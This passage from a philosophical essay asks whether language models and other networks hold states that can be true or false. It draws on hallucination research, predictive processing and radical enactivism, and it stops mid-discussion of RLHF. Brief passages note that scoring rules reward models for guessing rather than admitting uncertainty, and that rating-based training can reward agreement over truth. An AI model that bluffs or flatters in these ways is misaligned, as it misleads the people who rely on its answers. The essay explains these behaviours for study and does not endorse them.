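They explain such errors by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement and recognizing one. Any language model can do the second task, because it gives each statement a probability. Let 𝒱 be the set of valid statements and ℰ the set of plausible false ones, and count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|ℰ|. The test uses equal numbers of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. If err_iiv is the share that the model misclassifies, then the share of false statements among those it generates, err, satisfies

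err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |𝒱|/|ℰ| − δ

The term |𝒱|/|ℰ| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. If both terms are negligible and the model misclassifies 10% of statements, at least 20% of the statements it generates will be false. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

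Birthdays are an extreme case, because no pattern links them to names. The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many similar facts don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear often in the training data.

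Later training reduces hallucination, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, a model that is 70% likely to be right would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average by answering, so it should decline. With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

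*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations for hallucination. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answers on every possible input. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth. Kalai and colleagues answer claims that hallucination is inevitable with the counterexample of a system that uses a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

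None of these explanations requires a false inner state. A model that has never come across Kalai's birthday may have no state about it, true or false, and still produce a date because the sentence requires one. This explains its three different answers better than a stored false belief does.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured how often four leading models of late 2025 gave wrong answers to 4,326 factual questions. They then added a check, in which the same model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers here follow from their published scores by subtraction:

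| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

More recent figures are harder to interpret. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a test called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, defines the rate as the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of those it doesn't get right. GPT-5.5 can therefore have a rate of 86% even though it answered 57% of all questions correctly.

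### When inner state and output disagree

Some hallucinations may involve a false inner state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline questions about people. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

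The same mechanism seems to misfire without intervention when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. If the active features mean "I know the answer", they were false, but if they mean "this name is familiar", they were accurate and later steps relied on them too much. Harding's test could show that suppressing the features prevents the mistake, but that result would fit either description.

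In other cases, the inner state seems to be right and the output wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that activations carry signals about whether a statement is accurate. Williams and colleagues describe several teams' attempts to use such signals to detect when a model's output contradicts its inner states, which could also help detect deliberate falsehood. But early probes for truth generalized poorly. To show that the model could have used the right answer, researchers would also have to strengthen the signal and see whether the output improves.

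*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a more controlled case, in which small artificial agents communicate in signals they have learned. The experimenters sometimes replaced the signal an agent had selected with another, and trained a probe to detect the replacements from the agent's internal state. In the strictest test, they drew the replacements from the agent's own range of likely signals so that none would stand out. The probe was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% when the experimenters shuffled the labels and about 75% for always guessing the more common case. When they replaced the signal with silence, accuracy was only 77.3%. The agent's state therefore carries some information about a mismatch between the signal it selected and the one sent.

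### Whose standard it is

A radical enactivist can accept all these results and reply that people supplied the standard each time. They labelled the dogs, wrote the rules of Othello and decided that a birthday question calls for the true date. Harding openly stipulates the task and the measure of good performance, so that she doesn't have to settle whether a model has meaning independently of human interpretation. Her third condition shows that a state can be wrong relative to a task, but not that the task is the network's own.

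A defender of content can answer that training changed the weights according to one particular standard, so it is more than an observer's description. This is a good reply to the charge that any standard would do, but it doesn't answer the older objection that the standard is one of usefulness. The labels in the dog example also show that training can reward agreement with people's mistakes.

Mark Bickhard sets a stronger requirement, that the system itself must be able to detect its error. Animals learn from their mistakes, so he thinks a mistake must make a difference to the animal and not just to someone watching it. This is a problem for theories that base error on evolutionary history, because a frog that snaps at a pellet can't consult that history to discover its mistake, though it can register that it is still hungry.

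Training a network consists of correcting its errors, but this alone doesn't meet Bickhard's demand, because the training program, not the network, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights. Once training ends, the weights no longer change in response to mistakes. Within a single calculation, some of the Othello network's neurons push the code for a square the wrong way and later layers correct it. This resembles Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's machine that tries one key after another, because the result improves without anything in the network having to register that the earlier state was wrong.

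Calibration looks more promising. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and can evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. But a system can be well calibrated without detecting any particular mistake. A model that gave each of 365 dates the same probability would be perfectly calibrated about birthdays, but would be wrong more than 99% of the time if it had to name a date.

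The evidence is stronger when a model acts on its uncertainty. In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told models in advance how many points they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often as the reward rose, so they have some usable measure of how likely they are to be right. But the measure is poor. When the rules were equivalent to losing three or nine points for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better never to answer.

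The check for agreement cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for three of the four models. It detects a conflict between two answers, which is a sign of error but not the error itself, so it misses any mistake that the model makes twice. The researchers also had to build this procedure around the model, whereas a reasoning model can do some checking without such help. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably counts letters. Its written steps expose the individual letters, which are hard to get at when a model receives text in larger chunks.

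By Bickhard's standard, models can detect some conflicts among their own states and outputs, but such a conflict shows only that something is wrong somewhere. To find out that an answer doesn't fit the world, a system needs feedback from the world. A coding agent gets this feedback when it runs its program and sees a test fail, and it then rewrites the faulty part. If it expected the test to pass, the failure contradicts that expectation even if no one observes it. Hutto and Myin can describe this as a system adjusting to a bad outcome, as the frog does when it stays hungry, whereas on Bickhard's theory of truth the expectation was false.

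## Prediction with and without content

A coding agent compares an expectation with the world when it runs its program. According to predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, people and animals constantly do something similar. Their brains predict incoming sensory signals and use any mismatch, called prediction error, to correct themselves. The words "prediction" and "error" suggest states that can be true or false, so the theory seems to count against radical enactivism. The theory also bears on language models, which learn from errors in predicting the next word.

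Anderson's *Of Bayes and Bullets* describes the mechanism in neutral terms. The brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, down to the sense organs and muscles. Predictions pass down the hierarchy, and the differences between predicted and actual activity pass back up, adjusting the higher levels so that their next predictions fit better.

### One step of correction

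In the simplest case, a level has one state, μ, which serves as its prediction of an input s. The level then corrects μ by part of the error:

μ_new = μ + [π_s / (π_s + π_μ)] × (s − μ)

Here π_s is the precision of the input and π_μ the precision of the prediction. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is high when a quantity is reliable. The fraction in square brackets is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the error the level corrects.

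Suppose someone reaches for a cup. The current state predicts a distance of 50 centimetres, but the signal from the eyes corresponds to 56, so the error is 6. If such predictions are typically off by 2 centimetres, their precision is 1/2² = 0.25. In good light the visual signal is typically off by only 1 centimetre, which gives it a precision of 1. The fraction of the error added to the state is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the new state is 50 + 0.8 × 6 = 54.8. In dim light the signal might typically be off by 4 centimetres. Its precision falls to 0.0625, the fraction falls to 0.2, and the same error moves the state only to 51.2.

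This rule is a special case of Bayes' theorem, which Anderson writes in roughly this form:

P(B|E) = P(E|B) P(B) / Σ P(E|B′) P(B′)

The theorem gives the probability of a belief B after some evidence E. It multiplies B's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if B is true, then divides by the sum of the same product for all the candidate beliefs B′. If the uncertainty about both the prediction and the signal follows a bell curve, the update rule gives the most probable distance.

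### Generative models

A real level has to predict inputs that look nothing like their causes, such as the pattern of light that a cup casts on the retina. For this it needs a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden causes c and to the inputs s that they produce:

p(s, c) = p(s|c) p(c)

Running the model forwards means picking a cause and generating an input it might produce. On this theory, perception is the reverse process of finding the causes that would best explain the input.

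The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), illustrates this with a network that Geoffrey Hinton built to recognize handwritten digits. It learned to produce images of digits, not just to label them, through connections from its higher layers to its lower ones. After some further tuning, it could classify badly written digits it had never encountered. Clark notes that the network differs in important ways from predictive processing, in which the downward predictions continue all the time, not just during learning.

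According to the theory, action can also reduce error. In a blog post, *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, Clark imagines predicting that he is looking at his cat when he is facing a computer screen. He can eliminate the error by changing the prediction or by turning his head towards the cat, which is sitting beside him on the desk.

### Two readings of the same equation

Representationalists interpret the mathematics literally. For Gładziejewski, a generative model is a structural representation, like a map, because relations among its variables mirror causal relations in the world. The brain uses prediction error to detect when the map is wrong. Daniel Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, accepts the resemblance but thinks that the model's contents are relative to the organism and serve its practical success, so the model need not represent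 the organism's surroundings objectively.

Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy try to measure misrepresentation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Harding used to compare a probe's prediction with the truth. Suppose that a shape on a chair could be a cat or a cushion. Given the input, the brain's generative model implies that the two are equally likely, but a quick approximation settles on 80% for the cat. The divergence is

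0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

Both sets of probabilities belong to the brain, so comparing them requires no information from outside it. But this also means the divergence doesn't measure whether the brain is right about the world. If the approximation had matched the model at 50%, the divergence would have been zero whatever was on the chair. If the model were inaccurate about cats, the brain could be badly wrong with no divergence.

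Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, object that the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures information and not content, because it amounts to covariation. The best-known link between divergence and covariation is mutual information, which is one kind of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Not every such divergence measures covariation, but their conclusion can be supported without assuming that it does. The probabilities for a fair die and a loaded one also diverge by this measure, and neither die misrepresents the other. To treat a divergence as misrepresentation, we must already have a reason to think that one set of probabilities is about something.

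Hutto makes a related distinction between the predictions that people make, which have content, and the brain's "expectations", which do not. If perceiving isn't basically a matter of representing the world, he argues, then basic perceptions are not right or wrong. The two sides can therefore use the same update rule for the person reaching for the cup, and disagree only about what its terms describe:

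| Term | Representationalist reading | Enactivist reading |
|---|---|---|
| μ | An estimate that the cup is 50 cm away | A state that readies the arm for a reach of 50 cm |
| s − μ | How far the estimate is from the evidence | A difference that changes the state |
| Precision | How far to trust the estimate and the evidence | How strongly the difference changes the state |
| The update | An inference about the cup | A better adjustment to the cup |

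Anderson supports the second reading with an example from artillery. Bayes' theorem was useful early on for aiming guns, and automated targeting computers still seem to use it. Such a computer takes in measurements and changes its settings until the gun is aimed at the target, but it doesn't believe anything. Bayesian updating can therefore adjust a mechanism that has no beliefs, and it is an open question whether the brain is updating beliefs or only adjusting a mechanism. A defender of content could say that the computer's states, like those of Raleigh's calculator, have content derived from people, but the updating would be the same without that content.

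Anderson also points out that if the brain represents whatever it predicts, most of it should represent other parts of the brain, because each level predicts the activity of the level below and only the lowest predicts the activity of the sense organs. A representationalist needs another reason to say that the higher levels represent things like cups and cats. Gładziejewski's appeal to structure is one such reason, although structural similarity alone doesn't determine what a map represents.

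### Clark's middle position

Clark distinguishes a conservative reading, on which the brain looks for the hypothesis that best explains its input, from a radical one that he prefers. On the radical reading, prediction error indicates information that the animal has not yet used to guide its actions. The equations are the same on both readings. When a commenter asked how radical he meant to be, Clark said that he still accepts internal representations. He calls their contents "alien" because they mix estimates of the world with estimates of the animal's own uncertainty and recipes for action, and because no sentence would translate them well.

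He rejects a "really radical" reading that describes only loops of activity that keep the organism alive, because it does not explain why downward signals differ in kind from upward ones. In his view, the difference makes sense only if something compares predictions with inputs, and if those predictions come from a model learned from past inputs.

Inman Harvey, who works on evolutionary robotics, challenged this in a comment on Clark's introductory post. He wrote that a wiring diagram does not come with parts labelled "error", and asked for a test that anyone could apply to a drinks machine, a thermostat or a sunflower that turns overnight to where the sun will rise. Clark answered that "error" names a functional role. Engineers at a nuclear power plant, he said, label some signals as departures from the state a model predicts, without supposing that any part of the circuit understands them.

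This is a good answer to Harvey, but it weakens the case against Hutto. If a signal's role in a circuit is enough to make it an error signal, an enactivist can use the term too. Clark shows that the theory needs a learned model and a comparison, which rules out the most radical reading, but he doesn't show that the model has accuracy conditions.

Gärtner and Clowes (2017) argue in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing* that Hutto's version has its own drawbacks. Without content, they say, only the mathematics of neural networks remains, and it becomes harder to understand how an embodied brain deals with its environment. This argument seems hasty, because Hutto can still say that a state is directed at the cup and explain how learning tuned it. But they are right that he needs to explain what scientists gain by giving up a vocabulary in which they developed the theory.

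### Bootstrap heaven and bootstrap hell

Clark argues that a brain can acquire a generative model through prediction itself, which he calls "a kind of bootstrap heaven". Knowing some grammar helps someone predict the next word of a sentence, and trying to predict the next word is a good way to learn grammar. The learner soon hears or reads the actual word, so they don't need a teacher. They don't need much knowledge at the start either. Clark describes a 1995 algorithm that trained a network to recognize inputs and to generate them. Each task seems to require the network to have mastered the other already, but by alternating between them it could improve at both, even from small random weights.

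Hutto replied that this heaven is really "bootstrap hell". His target is a guessing game that Clark uses as an illustration, and which Gärtner and Clowes retell. One player describes what another can see in the first player's living room, for example a vase of yellow flowers on the table. The second player objects if the description is wrong and otherwise stays silent. The game works because both players already know what vases and flowers are. A brain has no such start, so Hutto's argument runs roughly as follows:

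1. According to Clark, the brain perceives by guessing how things are in the world.
2. To make a guess, it must already have contents in which to frame it.
3. The senses supply only signals that covary with the world, and covariation is not content.
4. The brain can't get its first contents by guessing, because guessing requires them.
5. Clark's account therefore doesn't explain how the guessing begins.

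Hutto thinks Clark must either keep representational contents and solve the hard problem of content, or drop them and revise his account of guessing.

Gärtner and Clowes think error correction itself could fix the content. On their view, a predictive brain alters its model whenever a prediction fails, much as selection removes unsuccessful genes. The relevant history therefore runs up to the latest encounter, and Hutto's objection about content fixed in the distant past would not apply. They compare this with Luc Steels's robots, which developed shared word meanings by playing language games in which other robots had to interpret the words successfully. This is a good reply to the objection about timing, but correction by prediction error may still favour usefulness over truth.

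In a reply to *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, Piekarski (2017) denies that Hutto can separate a person's contentful predictions from the brain's contentless expectations. He argues that in a single model with many levels, the lower predictions depend on the content of the higher ones. But he concedes that having conditions of satisfaction, meaning ways the world must be for a state to succeed, is not enough to solve the hard problem. Dependence between levels doesn't solve it either, since a person's deliberate guess also depends on blood flow, which has no content.

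### Korbak's reply from unsupervised learning

In *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, Korbak (2019) uses evidence from deep learning to argue, against Hutto, that unsupervised learning can produce representations with content. He also argues that Hutto and Myin's own account of how content began assumes a similar bootstrapping. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines unsupervised learning as learning without feedback from an external teacher. One reason to expect it to work, according to DeepMind (2019), is that images, video and text are rich in structure, whereas labels and rewards are sparse.

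A language model shows how the process can start. Before training, a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 words might give each of them a probability of about 1 in 50,000 after "the cat". If the next word is "slept", training pushes the score of each word up or down in proportion to

y − p

where p is the probability that the network gave the word, and y is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all the others. The push for "slept" is almost 1 at first. Once the network gives the word a probability of 30%, it is 0.7. Like the rule for the cup, this one subtracts a predicted value from an actual one. Many of the words that follow "cat" also follow "dog", so training gives the two words similar corrections and their lists of numbers become similar. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition*, explain that researchers can then measure how alike two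 words are by the geometry of these lists.

Korbak cites language models including word2vec (2013), which learned a single list of numbers for each word; ELMo (2018), whose lists also depended on the rest of the sentence; and GPT-2 (2019), which could continue a text for several paragraphs. None of them needed to have concepts before it could start predicting.

This is a strong objection to the second premise of Hutto's argument, at least if a "guess" is just an output that a learning rule can compare with what happens next. The first outputs are random, but learning can start from them. If a guess must instead have content, the untrained network isn't guessing, and Hutto can ask when its outputs become guesses. Korbak could answer that there is no exact moment, just as there is none when a child's babbling becomes speech. But a gradual change still needs an explanation, and in the child's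 case we at least know that the change ends in speech.

The later Othello network strengthens Korbak's case. It used a model of a board that its sequences never showed, whereas similar lists for similar words might only have summarized which words occur together. Its games were also random, so this structure didn't come from anything people had written. The taxi and orbit experiments weaken the case somewhat, because they suggest that good prediction doesn't guarantee such a model.

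Hutto can accept all of this and still deny that the structure has content. But Korbak's examples explain how prediction begins, which removes much of what was distinctive in the bootstrap argument. Gärtner and Clowes had already complained that Hutto's case against predictive processing is his usual argument against content in basic minds, with nothing specific to prediction. If the learning can start without content, the rest of his case depends on that older argument.

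### Next-word training and the predictive brain

Korbak's reply also assumes that language models are similar enough to predictive brains. One difference is that a language model's predictions during training have no effect on the text, whereas a person can act on a prediction by turning towards the cat. When the model generates text, its predictions do affect its later input. The tutorial slides *Deep Unsupervised Learning* describe such a model as picking a sample from its own prediction and feeding it back in as if it were real data. The word it picks therefore always appears in its text, but someone who reaches for a cup may find that it isn't there.

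Language models also differ from predictive processing in when they use error. In predictive processing, error changes the brain's activity from moment to moment and its connections over longer periods. A standard language model uses its prediction error only in training, to change the weights. When the trained model is in use, a surprising word still affects its next prediction, but the model does not have to calculate the difference between the word and the prediction. Its layers also do not each predict the layer below, since training compares only the final output with the text.

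None of this matters much to Korbak's point about how learning begins, because he needs only one kind of system that starts without content and acquires structure from prediction. It matters more to Gärtner and Clowes, whose account ties content to continual correction. A model with fixed weights could keep the content it gained in training, but new encounters would not revise that content as they do in a brain. Action matters to all enactivists, because they think perceiving is something an animal does. They could accept that a language model predicts and still deny that it perceives. A model that runs programs or controls a robot is a closer comparison to an animal, because its actions can fail.

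The amount of training data matters if the aim is to explain human brains. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, estimate that the most effective language models of the time trained on about a thousand times as much language as a typical child receives. The models' success shows that prediction can yield a great deal of grammar, but not that it could do so from a child's experience. The objects of prediction also differ, since a brain predicts light, sound and pressure, whereas a language model predicts sentences by people who were already making true and false claims. Hutto and Myin can therefore say that any content a language model has may come from those people and not from prediction.

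## Whether language gives language models content

Hutto and Myin accept that people make true and false statements, so they need to explain how creatures without content came to do so. They call this the problem of the natural origins of content. If they are right that creatures get content by joining human linguistic practices, language models might get it in the same way, since they learn from the statements people make. This could be true whatever we decide about networks trained on board games.

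Hutto and Satne (2015) set out an early version of the account in *The natural origins of content*. They proposed giving up the assumption that being directed at something always involves content. *Content, Control and Display* (2015), a commentary on their paper, describes how they draw on the traditions of naturalistic reduction, sophisticated behaviourism, and pragmatism, which starts from social practices.

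### From responding to claiming

Suppose a group of early humans lives by gathering fruit. The account would go roughly like this:

1. Natural selection and learning tune the members to ripe fruit and to one another. Their responses are directed at these things without describing them.
2. The members copy one another and scold anyone who behaves differently, for example by hiding food that the others share. The group now has a right way of doing things.
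3. A certain sound acquires a settled use. When someone makes it, the others bring baskets, and they scold anyone who makes it at the wrong moment.
4. Someone says that there is fruit by the river. Another member goes there, finds none and objects. The speaker then has to defend the claim or take it back.

Truth and falsity arise only at the last step, when people begin to make claims. Before that, a mistake is just a departure from what the group does, so the whole group can't be mistaken. Afterwards, everyone can agree that there is fruit by the river and still be wrong. Hutto and Myin borrow a phrase from the philosopher Huw Price, who says that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves".

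In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) discusses Wittgenstein's example of a child who learns to bring a slab when a bricklayer calls "slab!", much as a dog learns to fetch. The child only has to tell the sounds apart and connect each one with carrying a certain kind of brick. If the bricklayer usually asks for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child may start bringing the pyramid without waiting for the call. The bricklayer may then assume that the child is also planning a tower, although the child has only learned the sequence. A child who brings a block instead of a slab has made a mistake but hasn't said anything false.

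Critics have questioned most of the steps. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, dispute Hutto and Satne's description of the directedness that comes before content. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, objects that the radical enactivist account assumes the transitions between steps without explaining them in detail. In that account, biological functions make social recognition and conformity possible, and these in turn allow creatures to join practices that involve content.

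Hutto and Myin present their version, which has several levels, as a broad outline. They say that the arrival of content puts a "kink" in the evolutionary story without breaking it. *From Deed to Word* denies even a kink, because it treats making claims as a further extension of action that doesn't make minds different in kind. On that view, it would be a mistake to look for a line that a language model has or hasn't crossed.

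Matthew Harvey raised a more basic objection in a 2015 response to *Radicalizing Enactivism*. He thought the book combined a powerful argument against representation in cognition with an old-fashioned representational view of language, in which sentences are abstract public objects that express propositions. He argued that this view faces its own version of the hard problem of content. He suggested that literate people find the view hard to give up because words feel to them like copies of abstract forms with fixed meanings. He would rather explain how people's patterns of attention become stable and similar as they learn a language.

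The four steps partly answer Harvey, since they derive the standards for sentences from what people do, but they still end with sentences that are true or false in the traditional sense. In a related comment on Hutto and Myin's post, Carl Sachs wrote that they sometimes seem to accept Fodor's idea of content, and at other times sound closer to Robert Brandom, for whom content comes from social norms about what follows from what. If Harvey is right, human speech lacks the kind of content that Hutto and Myin describe, so language models can't differ from people by lacking it.

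### A signalling game

Korbak also challenges the natural-origins account, illustrating his argument with the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Skyrms built on the signalling games that David Lewis devised in 1969. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that arbitrary signals can acquire conventional meanings in these games.

In the simplest game, one monkey sees either a leopard or an eagle, each half the time, and makes call A or call B. A second monkey hears the call but can't see the predator. Both monkeys benefit if the second climbs a tree when there is a leopard and hides in a bush when there is an eagle.

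Neither call means anything at first. In a model of how the monkeys learn, each one chooses by drawing balls from urns. The caller has an urn for leopards, with one ball for each call, and a similar urn for eagles. The hearer has an urn for each call, with one ball for climbing and one for hiding. When they succeed, each puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind. If the caller draws A at the first leopard and the hearer climbs, the chance of A at the next leopard rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that the hearer climbs at the next A. Chance successes like this break the symmetry between the calls, and further successes reinforce the difference. In this simple game, the monkeys almost certainly end up with one call for each predator.

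Skyrms identifies a signal's informational content with its effect on the probabilities of states and actions, as *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) explains. For each state, we can calculate

log₂[P(state | signal) / P(state)]

At the start, call A leaves the probability of a leopard at 0.5, so the result is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. Later, suppose the caller uses A for 90% of leopards and 10% of eagles. Hearing A now makes a leopard 90% likely, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 for the leopard and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 for the eagle. The amount of information in the call is the average of these values weighted by the new probabilities, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits. When the monkeys never make mistakes, each call carries one bit.

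*A model of interaction semantics* objects to measuring meaning this way, because two different signals can carry the same number of bits about someone's actions. The separate figures for leopards and eagles distinguish call A from call B. But call A also raises the probability of climbing, so the figures don't determine whether it means "leopard" or "climb".

It is also hard to see how a call could be false. While the caller still uses A for one eagle in ten, A doesn't rule out an eagle, so using it for an eagle contradicts nothing. If the caller never uses A for eagles, A does rule them out, but then it is never wrong. Someone could say that A means what it would mean in the perfect system the monkeys are learning towards, so that an occasional A for an eagle is false. But this brings back the idea that a history of success supplies a standard of truth, which Hutto and Myin reject. Hutto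 and Myin could also stop describing signalling in terms of information. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reports that Skyrms thought signalling could often be described equally well as a flow of information or as coordination, and that he preferred information, whereas Lewis had emphasized coordination.

### Korbak's second argument

Hutto's "bootstrap hell" objection was that a brain can't get its first contents by guessing, because a guess already has content. Korbak replies that the natural-origins account assumes an equivalent bootstrapping. We can spell out the parallel as follows:

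1. A practice of making claims needs people who make claims and people who treat them as claims.
2. Before the practice exists, nobody can do either.
3. If a community can nevertheless get from mere responses to claims by a series of small steps, then it isn't a general objection to a process that it starts without content and ends with it.
4. So Hutto needs some other reason to deny that a brain could get content in this way.

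Skyrms's game makes the parallel closer, because its players don't have to be people or animals. The caller and the hearer could be two groups of neurons, or two layers of a network that learn together. If the monkeys' calls acquire content, it is hard to say why signals between layers couldn't.

Hutto and Myin can answer that the calls don't have content either, because the game has only public signals, and nobody in it objects to a call or takes one back. More complex signals wouldn't change this. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* describes receivers that learn the meaning of each part of a message separately, so they might understand "leopard" and "north" in new combinations. Such signals are more like sentences, but the players still don't use them to make claims.

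This answer moves the bootstrapping to the last step, the one Heras-Escribano found least explained. Korbak's argument therefore overcomes the bootstrap objection. But it doesn't show that brains or networks have content before language, because Hutto and Myin have other reasons for denying that. They can also point out that people in a community check the world for themselves and disagree, which may be what makes a standard independent of any one of them.

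### Applying the account to language models

Hutto and Myin developed their account for human beings, so applying it to language models is a reconstruction, and they might apply it differently. Training tunes a model to its text, which may be enough for target-directedness. The model also uses public symbols with great skill, though it learned them in an unusual order, since a child shares activities with other people long before it can talk. But the account is meant to explain both how practices of using public symbols first arose and how individuals master them. These practices already exist when a model is trained, as they do when a child is born, so the model only has to master them. The main question is whether a model ever makes a claim and answers for it, and philosophers have responded in four ways.

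One view is that language models capture only the traces of linguistic practice. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (Durt, Froese and Fuchs, 2023) argues that language is meaningful because it scaffolds people's interactions and mental lives. People constantly reuse and rearrange familiar patterns of words. A model can pick up these patterns from text and recombine them into something that makes sense to a reader, without having any of the experience that went into the original text. On this account, the models' success mainly shows how much of human language follows patterns.

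Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, add that a text dataset can't contain a whole language, because language is something people do together. They think language requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that things can go badly for the speaker. At a job interview, for example, an applicant manages tone, gesture and timing as well as words, and each remark responds to the interviewer and creates something new to deal with. They think the simplest real linguistic activity is more like playing with an infant who can't yet talk than like producing grammatical sentences without a body.

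They compare the difference between model output and human language to the difference between an Airbus and a hummingbird. The analogy is awkward for them because an Airbus does fly. It supports their claim that we can learn little from models about how people speak, but it leaves open whether models speak in some other way. The original enactivists, who connect mind with life, also require precariousness, but Hutto and Myin's four steps don't obviously include it.

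Others may say that a model's text has content only through its readers. If a railway timetable lists a train at 9.15 and the train leaves at 9.30, the timetable is false, although the paper isn't claiming anything. A model's sentences are likewise true or false by the conventions of English, which belong to the whole community, so a sentence that nobody reads can still be false. This view explains hallucinations without giving the model any content of its own, and it fits easily with radical enactivism. Its weakness is that the railway company vouches for the timetable, while often no person has checked or even read what a model writes, so if the model isn't making the claim, there may be nobody who is.

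In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) think language models have content because of the role their sentences play in inference. They draw on Brandom, who explains meaning by the norms that govern inference among language users. For example, someone who claims that a scarf is red is committed to its being coloured, and can't also claim that it is green all over. This approach starts with language rather than inner states, so they can stay neutral about whether a model has a mind. At least for language models, they reject the view that a sentence's meaning is its truth conditions, because what counts as true for a model depends on its training data.

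That last argument is too hasty. A person who has read only inaccurate books will say many false things, but their sentences still have ordinary truth conditions, which is why we can call them false. Brandom's theory also requires more than a reliable disposition, such as a model's habit of nearly always following "red" with "coloured". The theory is about what speakers ought to infer, and someone has to hold the model to those norms.

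The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced language models are full speakers and thinkers. They begin with ordinary descriptions of what the models do, such as answering a question or suggesting a restaurant. Someone who answers a question normally believes the answer, and someone who makes a suggestion normally has a purpose in making it. So if the descriptions are correct, the models probably have beliefs and goals. Critics reply that models lack something essential, such as a body. In each case, Cappelen and Dever ask whether speakers need it and whether models lack it.

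A radical enactivist will object to calling a model's output an answer, since that already treats it as a claim. People say that a calculator gives the answer without meaning that it believes anything. But a calculator can't defend its answer when someone questions it, and a language model sometimes appears to. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a position between accounts that overstate what language models are and accounts that understate it, and pay special attention to whether the models are agents. Agency matters here because only an agent could stand by a claim.

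### Pretraining on text alone

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a flat-Earth pamphlet, it will probably argue that the Earth is flat, and given half an astronomy textbook, it will describe a round Earth. It isn't committed to either claim, since pretraining rewarded it only for matching the text.

The training text contains many arguments in which people challenge each other and back down, so the model learns what a withdrawal looks like. But it hasn't taken part in those arguments, just as someone who reads court transcripts hasn't given evidence in the trials. Durt and colleagues' description fits this case very well. The inferentialist can say that the model has learned which sentences tend to support which others, but nobody holds it to the consequences of what it writes. Cappelen and Dever's argument is also weakest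 here, because the model is better described as continuing a document than as answering a question.

### Correction by people

After pretraining, people correct many models more directly. Arai and Tsugawa describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model r learns by reducing the loss

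L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where x is the prompt, y_w the response people preferred, y_l the one they liked less, E an average over many comparisons, and σ the same squeezing function that a linear probe uses. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". If the reward model scores them at 1 and 0.5, then σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. If it learns to score them at 3 and 0, then σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. The language model's own training then maximizes

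E[r(x, y) − β · KL(new ‖ old)]

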